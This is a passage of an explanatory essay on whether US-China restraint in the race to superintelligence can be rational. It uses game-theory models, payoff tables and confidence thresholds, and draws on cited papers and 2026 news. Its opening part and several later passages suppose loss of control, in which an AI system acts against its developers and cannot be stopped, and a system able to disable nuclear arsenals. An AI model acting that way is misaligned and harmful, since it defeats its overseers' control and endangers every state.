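# Can Global Stability Rest on Rational Restraint Between AI Powers?

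## What rational restraint means and how game theory represents it

A state shows rational restraint when it doesn't take an available action because it expects to be better off without it, given what its rival will do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held weapons that could destroy the other, and neither fired them. Some writers expect similar conduct from the United States and China, the two leading states in artificial intelligence (AI), because they think each government can see an advantage for itself in not racing, attacking or dominating the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state in developing the most advanced AI.

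The American government does not currently act on that view. After a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Earlier that month, his adviser David Sacks said of Chinese promises about AI, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). During the Washington visit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

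There may be little time to settle this question. Companies already use AI agents to develop new AI, and if each generation helps to build a better one, a small lead could quickly become very large. This process may end in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two old dangers and a new one in a race to build it. The old dangers are that the state that starts the race may lose it, and that fear of a shift in the balance of power may set off a war. The new danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it, harming every state.

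### What does and does not count as rational restraint

Rational restraint is defined by the reason for holding back, which an observer cannot see, so moral restraint can look exactly the same from outside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes developers that drop out of the race because they refuse to destroy humanity themselves, even if they expect somebody else to do it anyway. Such a developer may hold back against its own interest, whereas a rationally restrained one would start building again as soon as it stood to gain from doing so. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, relies on this difference when it argues that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest and "not a moral concession".

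Legal compulsion is harder to separate from rational restraint, since no authority above states can force them to keep a treaty. A treaty mostly works by changing what each party stands to gain or lose, through inspections, sanctions or damage to its reputation, so keeping it may itself be rational restraint. States also hold back where no duty binds them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. According to an analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. Each had its own reasons for the policy.

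A state also does not show restraint when it merely lacks the means to act. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It is difficult to tell from outside how much of this is choice and how much is a shortage of chips. The difference matters because a state that lacks only the means will build once it has them.

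"Restraint" is also the name of a school of American foreign policy that favours fewer military commitments abroad and more reliance on trade and diplomacy. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply its ideas to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Their version includes heavy investment in domestic computing power and energy, and permissive regulation of technology companies. A government could follow this advice closely while building superintelligence as fast as it could.

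### Four things a state may refrain from

One way a state can show restraint is by not building superintelligence. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can practise alone, such as using a lead to do safety work, from collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because of some interaction between them.

Secondly, a state may refrain from using AI in war or in a crisis, or at least from letting it decide without a human.

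Thirdly, it may refrain from attacking a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that states will not show this restraint. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out their argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, to prevent it. Such attacks would be preventive, meaning that they aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to forestall an imminent strike.

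Fourth, a state that already has a lead may refrain from exploiting it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "restraint" only in this sense. They imagine the United States nearing a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position. They look for ways to convince other states that the United States would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries. They expressly set aside the option of never building the system.

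A state can be restrained in one of these respects and not in another. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked how this fitted with winning the race, Bessent treated the two as separate and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." China's nuclear policy is similar. Officially, Beijing will never use nuclear weapons first, yet a Pentagon estimate cited by Asia Financial had its arsenal growing from 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. A government might also do the reverse, halting its own superintelligence project but bombing the data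 centres of a rival that carried on.

Two of the four, building and attacking, bear directly on strategic stability, a condition in which no power sees a gain in striking first or in racing to upset the balance. In the Cold War it rested on mutual vulnerability, since each side could expect a devastating reply to any attack. Patell and Guest note that Washington at times designed its nuclear forces to preserve this condition, even though doing so reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. Superintelligence might undo it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if such a system could disable a nuclear arsenal, for example by cyberattack, China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action against the American project. It is far from certain that a system could do this. Rendall and colleagues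 report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from disabling an arsenal. They reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to launch an attack.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about.

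*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather be together than be in their favourite shop alone. Call the friends Karin and Paul and suppose, using invented numbers, that company is worth 2 to each of them and the favourite shop is worth 1. If Karin expects Paul to go to his favourite, she gets 2 by joining him and 1 by going to hers. Joining him is her best reply, the action with the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. If Paul expects Karin to go to his favourite, he gets 3 by going there and 0 by going to the other shop.

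Each is then giving a best reply to the other, and neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call such a set of choices an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. Meeting at Karin's favourite is an equilibrium as well, for the same reasons, and nothing in the payoffs settles which of the two the friends will reach. (Players may also choose at random with fixed probabilities, which adds further equilibria to some games; they can be left out here.)

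A dominant strategy is an action that is the best reply to anything the other player might do. A player who has one can choose it without knowing the rival's intentions.

In game theory, a rational player picks the action that best serves its preferences, given what it expects the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that standard treatments also assume that each player knows the other is rational, knows how the other values the outcomes, and knows that the other knows this too. The preferences need not be wise or peaceful, and an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

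### Five games

Consider two states, A and B, each of which can build (push on towards superintelligence) or pause (hold back). Four payoffs describe the situation of each:

- T, the temptation payoff, for building while the rival pauses
- R, the reward, when both pause
- P, the punishment, when both build
- S, the sucker's payoff, for pausing while the rival builds

When the states choose only once and each knows what to expect of the other, the order of these payoffs is enough to identify the game. In the tables, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's rank comes first.

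The Prisoner's Dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
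| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by building. Building is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a state that was certain its rival would pause would still build.

In the Stag Hunt, the payoff order is R > T > P > S. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) tells the story behind the name. Hunters surround a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. If one hunter chases a passing rabbit, that hunter eats lightly, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. Some authors call this game a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

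| Stag Hunt | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, A does best to pause if B pauses and to build if B builds. Mutual pausing and mutual building are both equilibria, but both sides prefer mutual pausing. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), global competition in AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, and the shared prize is partly the joint prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as escalation that starts from an exaggerated fear of the other side.

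Restraint is then rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too, a condition stated in Wagman (2026), *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. How much confidence is enough depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ranks in the table are quantities and that p is the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing then gives A an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p) and building gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is above one half. If pausing while B builds were much worse for A, say −3 instead of 1, p would have to exceed five sixths.

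Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so the collision (P) is the worst outcome.

| Chicken | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The equilibria in Chicken are the two lopsided outcomes, in which one state builds and the other gives way. A reputation for recklessness helps a state in this game, because a rival convinced that the state will build does best to pause. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks Chicken describes the AI race better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, with human extinction as the possible crash. That is true only if a state would rather let its rival build alone than have both build. Many people in Washington would deny that the United States has this preference.

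In Deadlock, at least one state prefers mutual building to mutual pausing. In the usual symmetric version, the order is T > P > R > S. Building is dominant, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the states have no common interest that an agreement could serve. In Harmony, pausing is dominant, for instance with the order R > S > T > P. Each state holds back whatever the other does, so they need no agreement.

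Writers on AI give these last two games little attention, perhaps wrongly. Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that observers should suspect Deadlock when they see conflict, before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and Harmony when they see cooperation. Wagner (1983) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. His warning has some force for AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, presents a model in which the favourite in the race can face Deadlock while its rival does not, if the risk of catastrophe is low enough. A president who believes that his country leads by a year or more, and who calls the technology "almost completely good" (Trump's words, quoted by VOA), may prefer the race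 to a mutual pause, though he may also be bargaining. If he does prefer the race, better verification that the other side is keeping an agreement would not change his mind.

### Why a rational state may still build

Being rational does not imply being restrained. What a rational state does depends on whether it prefers R or T if its rival pauses, and whether it prefers P or S if its rival builds. If it is sure that its rival will pause, it builds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, but pauses in the Stag Hunt.

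A state can face a Prisoner's Dilemma over building nuclear weapons and a Stag Hunt over using them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a simple numerical example. Suppose building the weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that alone has them can take 2 from its rival. Then building alone yields 1, and being the only one without them yields −2. If both build, each gets −1, and if neither does, each gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both build. The decision to use the weapons is a Stag Hunt. A state that strikes alone suffers retaliation and gets −2, against 0 if nobody strikes. If its rival is going to strike, striking as well gives −4 and holding back gives −5, because an attack destroys some of the rival's weapons. The same reasoning can therefore lead a state to build the weapons but not use them, as long as it expects its rival not to use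 them either.

Carlsmith gives an example in which a state's decision to rush depends on what its rival does. Suppose a government puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the government has a strong argument for rushing too, since coming first lowers the risk and leaves it in the stronger position if humanity survives. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and it may easily be that no gain in power is worth that.

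Most of the disagreement about AI is over how large the prize is and how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be, rather than over whether governments are rational. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that the rational move is to ignore the danger, because all countries share the risk of extinction while the winner alone takes the prize. Roussel and colleagues also assume self-interested states, but find that a moratorium serves each of them once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. In its models, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, while adding the accumulated risk of catastrophe can create conditions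 for cooperation. A numerical model of the race can show where changes in these assumptions turn one game into another.

Even when both sides agree that the AI race is close, that fact can support opposite advice. A writer in Lawfare argues that the closer the race, the more sense a truce makes, because both powers would then obtain transformative AI at around the same time and keep the present balance. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing is most likely when the two states are nearly even, since a little corner-cutting on safety can decide who wins. They also find cases in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard builds in the hope of overtaking it.

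Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, and those beliefs can be wrong. A government that thinks there is no real risk of losing control of AI will build regardless of what its rival does and see no point in an agreement to slow down, even if it would choose differently with better information. Mistakes about the rival can do as much harm. Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, yet both build because each believes the other will build anyway. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Each government's new data centres would then seem to confirm what the other had expected.

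## When mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the AI race

Sceptics of mutual restraint believe each side would go on building even if it knew the other had stopped. If they are right, the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Their opponents think the danger of losing control makes the race a Stag Hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with the prize for winning.

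### The sceptics' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any agreement to hold back on superintelligence to be fragile. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares such an agreement with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither could have gained much by cheating, because its rival would still have been able to destroy it. An agreement to keep no warheads would have been fragile, because a party that secretly rebuilt a few could have threatened everyone else. Aschenbrenner argues that if a lead of a few months in superintelligence is decisive, breakout (a dash for a decisive lead by a party that had agreed to hold back) is similarly "too easy".

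Aschenbrenner doubts that governments will think differently once they understand the danger. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much power it could gain from AI and how much it could lose by coming second.

He gives both the gain from breaking out and the fear that somebody else will do so as reasons to race. If the gain alone is enough, a state will build even when it is sure its rival won't, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, a state that builds does so out of fear that its rival will, and would stop if it lost that fear.

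Hunter Ash, a commentator on social media, objects to the nuclear comparison. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but he argues that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is far above 50%.

### The threshold between the two games

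Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, quotes both men in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and answers them with a simple model. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) makes an earlier version of the argument, that going fast is not clearly good even for the selfish. In Papenhausen's model, a state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it gains V, and its rival loses V. With probability q the winner loses control, causing a catastrophe in which each state loses D. If both states build, each has an even chance of coming first, and if neither does, nothing changes.

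The four payoffs are then:

- R, when both pause: 0
- T, for building while the rival pauses: (1 − q)V − qD
- P, when both build: −qD, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S, for pausing while the rival builds: −(1 − q)V − qD

Pausing is a best reply to a pause if T is no greater than R. This holds if (1 − q)V is no greater than qD, or equivalently, if q is at least V/(V + D). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below this threshold and a Stag Hunt above it.

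Suppose V is 10 and D is 100, numbers invented for illustration. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 9%. The payoffs on either side of it are as follows.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T, building alone | 4.5 | −12 |
| R, both pause | 0 | 0 |
| P, both build | −5 | −20 |
| S, pausing alone | −14.5 | −28 |

At 5%, a state does better by building whether its rival pauses or builds, and it gains 4.5 if the rival has paused. At 20%, building against a paused rival leaves it 12 worse off, so it prefers to pause too. If the rival builds, however, the state still prefers building (−20) to pausing (−28).

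Ash's figure of 50% is the correct threshold only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (D = V). Papenhausen finds that equality implausible, since in a catastrophe humans would completely lose control over the future and probably go extinct. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The condition includes neither the cost of losing nor a state's chance of coming first when both build. A state deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares the status quo with a gamble between victory and catastrophe, because a rival that has paused can't defeat it. So the cost of coming second, on which Aschenbrenner's and Ash's arguments rely heavily, can't by itself turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A prize that outweighs the loss can instead produce Deadlock, in which both states prefer a race to a mutual pause.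 If winning is worth 10 and losing costs nothing, this happens whenever q is below about 5%.

The ratio of D to V does matter, and here the sceptics have a better argument than Ash's. If governments come to value the prize more as they come to fear the catastrophe, V and D rise together and the threshold stays where it was. Aschenbrenner's point about governments waking up to AI can be read this way. A commenter on Papenhausen's post added that somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see the choice as between certain death and a very long life. Papenhausen replied that most people in government do not take life extension into account. The commenter thought they would start to at about the time they started to take extinction seriously.

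The model also assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous, because whichever superintelligence comes first can suppress any other. This assumption, by contrast, makes restraint harder to sustain. If the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, and the two risks are independent, then at q = 20% the chance of catastrophe when both build is 36%, and the payoff P falls from −20 to −36. Pausing alone still yields −28, so a state would hold back even if its rival did not, because joining the race would nearly double the risk of catastrophe. With V at 10 and D at 100, this happens once q exceeds 10%, which leaves only a narrow range of q where the game is a Stag Hunt. Whether restraint requires trust therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether a second superintelligence adds to the risk created by the first.

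### How sure a state must be of its rival

Even above the threshold, states may end up in the worse of the Stag Hunt's two equilibria. At q = 20%, each state gets −20 if both build and 0 if both pause. But a state that pauses alone gets −28, so neither has reason to stop unless it expects the other to stop too.

Let p again be the probability that a state assigns to its rival pausing. In Papenhausen's model, building instead of pausing always brings an expected gain of (1 − q)V: against a paused rival it turns no change into a victory, and against a rival that builds it turns defeat into an even chance. The extra cost of building is qD, but it arises only if the rival pauses, because a rival that builds exposes everyone to the danger anyway. Pausing is better, then, if p × qD is at least (1 − q)V. The state must be at least this confident that its rival will pause:

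p = (1 − q)V / (qD)

With V = 10 and D = 100, a government must be at least 40% confident that its rival will stop if q is 20%, and at least 90% confident if q is 10%. At the threshold, where q is about 9%, it must be certain. A government that puts the risk at 10% is therefore in a Stag Hunt, but it would need to be nearly certain that its rival would stop before it stopped too.

Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Suppose a state sees defeat as no better than catastrophe, so that its payoff is −100 for losing and still 10 for winning. At q = 20% the game remains a Stag Hunt, but pausing alone now yields −100 and mutual building −56. A state must therefore be 79% confident that its rival will pause, up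 from 40%, before pausing is the better choice. Papenhausen is right that fear of losing does not change the type of game, but it can still affect whether states pause or build.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about the trust required. They accept, for the sake of argument, the case for racing's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational and put survival first. They then argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the system was finished. A system able to defeat great powers' armies would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The system could only gain such an advantage by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to learn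 how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, so a democracy that won the race could stop being democratic.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman model the race as a Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches these payoffs only if the first number in each cell is the column player's.) With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. They conclude that even very imperfect verification of an agreement could suffice.

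Another example in the same paper leads to a much stricter requirement. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as equivalent to extinction. It therefore builds, because a 10% risk of ruin is better than a 20% risk. With these figures, it would pause only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build a superintelligence. The required confidence rises from 11% to 90% because pausing while the other side builds is only slightly worse than a race in the table, but as bad as extinction in this example.

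Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state needs less confidence that its rival will pause as the gap between the two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual building, widens. This does not hold in general. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, building alone 9, mutual building −100 and pausing alone −200. The equilibria are 110 apart, yet the state must be 99% sure that its rival will pause, because it loses 100 by pausing if the rival builds and only 1 by building if the rival pauses. A worse race lowers the required confidence only to the extent that it makes building alone less attractive or brings the payoff from mutual building closer to that from pausing alone.

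A state's promise to pause is weak evidence that it will. In the example with q at 20%, a state that secretly intends to build gets −12 if its rival pauses and −20 if its rival builds, so it has every reason to promise a pause to encourage its rival to pause. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one state binds itself to hold back as long as the other does, but they concede that no realistic commitment will outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Papenhausen claims only that an agreement is feasible in game theory, not that governments will reach one, and expects the hard part to be assuring each side that the other is complying.

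### A model with unequal rivals

The United States and China are not equally placed, and a state that builds alone is not certain to succeed. Roussel and colleagues allow for both facts. They build on earlier models, among them one from the RAND Corporation by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which takes account of returns that investment brings along the way. Their own model has five quantities:

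- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two states are equal.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably a given advantage produces a win.
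- s is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that builds, so building carries a 15% risk.

A state that builds while its rival pauses gains speed by neglecting safety. This boost is B = (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and if the two states are otherwise equal, the one that builds wins 82% of the time rather than 50%.

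Each state has one threshold for C above which it will pause if its rival pauses, and another above which it will pause even if its rival builds. Write L for the state's own chance of losing when both make the same choice. The thresholds are:

- against a rival that pauses: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1
- against a rival that builds: C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For equal states, L is one half, and with W = 1 the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states build, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the world of Trust, a Stag Hunt in which each pauses only if it expects the other to. If C is above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, and both pause without needing any assurance.

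These values of C cannot be compared directly with D in the simpler model, because they are measured from different zero points. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. Relative to that, winning is a gain of 0.5 and catastrophe is a loss of C + 0.5. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, as in the example with V = 10 and D = 100, C is 4.5, near the middle of the Stag Hunt range.

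The boundaries shift considerably when the prize or the uncertainty changes. The formulas give these values for two equal states:

| | Both build | Stag Hunt | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Greater uncertainty (σ) does the same because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. At σ = 0.2, a state that builds while an equal rival pauses wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ is better understood as how much luck matters in the race.

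If one state is ahead, a fourth world called Subversion can appear, in which the leader pauses and the laggard builds. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Subversion then occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard builds because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6 both pause, and below 1.4 both build. At this gap no value of C produces a Stag Hunt, so the laggard would need a reason to accept defeat, and assurances about the leader's intentions would not help.

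This result depends on what "pause" means in the model. Roussel and colleagues present their work as an argument for a moratorium, but when both states pause in their model, one of them still develops superintelligence and wins. Their pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. The difference matters a lot to a leader, because a careful race gives it a safe victory most of the time, while a genuine freeze would mean giving that victory up. Suppose both sides value a freeze at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, and that a state that breaks it alone is sure to come first. Breaking the freeze is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 whenever C is below about 2.3. In that range, the leader in the previous example would break a freeze, although it would never break a mutual pause as the model defines it.

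The 15% risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, and report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures are for advanced AI in general, not the choice between building and pausing, so 15% is at best a rough guess at the relevant risk. They also use the 15% twice in the model, as the risk itself and to calculate the speed boost. If the risk were 5% and the boost stayed at 1.5, equal states would race for any C below 6.8 instead of 1.6.

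Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern with a different model. Their players are two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm exceeds the safe level of capability, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria, and at high levels only the safe pace is. Faster safety research favours restraint, but the racing equilibrium remains even when research almost keeps up with the fastest possible development. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The outcomes come in the same order in very different models, which is some reason to believe in that order, but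 the levels of risk at which one outcome replaces another remain guesswork.

### Do governments hold these values?

Papenhausen believes most decision-makers already take the danger seriously enough to make the race a Stag Hunt. His evidence comes mainly from company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI catastrophe, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said the probability is not zero. A 10% probability is enough for a Stag Hunt if catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

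In September 2026 these executives behaved somewhat like players in a Stag Hunt. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked developers to slow down together and wrote that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma might also ask for a joint slowdown, either intending to cheat or hoping for a rule that everyone had to follow. David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from newer rivals.

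But company heads do not decide whether the United States will accept a pause, and the president seems to hold very different beliefs. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said of robots taking over the world, "That's not going to happen." He allowed for some "guardrails", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks*, but complained that critics were raising "things that won't happen". If these remarks reflect his beliefs, his q is close to zero, and no plausible value of D would make restraint rational for him.

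China's position is harder to read. Its foreign ministry rejected any attempt to hold back the country's technological development, and the state-backed newspaper Global Times said Amodei's essay showed a "Cold War" mentality, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Both were responding to his proposal to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology, so their objections reveal little about how likely Beijing thinks a catastrophe is. Papenhausen notes that Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but does not claim to know how much weight to give this. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

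Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if each government's estimate of the risk is above its own threshold, though the two estimates can differ. With V = 10 and D = 100 as before, suppose that Washington estimates q at 5% and Beijing at 20%. Washington builds regardless of what it expects Beijing to do. Beijing would prefer a mutual pause, but once it understands Washington's view it builds too, because by its own estimate its expected payoff is −20 if both build and −28 if only Washington does.

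Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They also cite polls in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity and 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Finally, they point to President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. They infer from this evidence that fear of losing control now drives state policy.

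The evidence for rising concern is good, and later polls add to it. Papenhausen cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The inference from this concern to state policy is much weaker. None of the measures that Roussel and colleagues list required anyone to slow down, and a government can fund a safety institute because it wants to race more safely. The American measures also date from the previous administration. Rendall and colleagues report that cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 removed most of the government's AI staff, including those working on safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

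American policy also doesn't look like that of a government that values victory above everything. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A state that placed an enormous value on V would hardly sell its rival the means of catching up. Rendall and colleagues also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In September 2026, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action on AI, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who discussed legislation on "catastrophic risks". But Congress remained divided and had passed nothing.

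## Why rational rivals may race towards a disaster both foresee

A Stag Hunt has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one, so two states that both fear a catastrophe can still end up racing towards it. Tan's model of such a race, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, is a preemption game, in which each player's reason to act is that the other may act first. In a commentary for the Lowy Institute, Tan applies the model to Washington and Beijing and concludes that both will race even if they think a catastrophe is likely. The model also implies that making the catastrophe worse would not slow them down.

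### Leading and following

Tan writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every cognitive task people can. Because Tan assumes that the first owner of AGI would dominate everyone else, the argument applies equally to superintelligence. Here, the leader is the first state to deploy a system, and the follower is the other state.

The leader pays an investment cost, I. With probability 1 − q the system is safe, and the leader gets the prize V, less any share S that goes to the follower. With probability q there is a catastrophe, which costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

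- for the leader: (1 − S)(1 − q)V − qD − I
- for the follower: S(1 − q)V − qD

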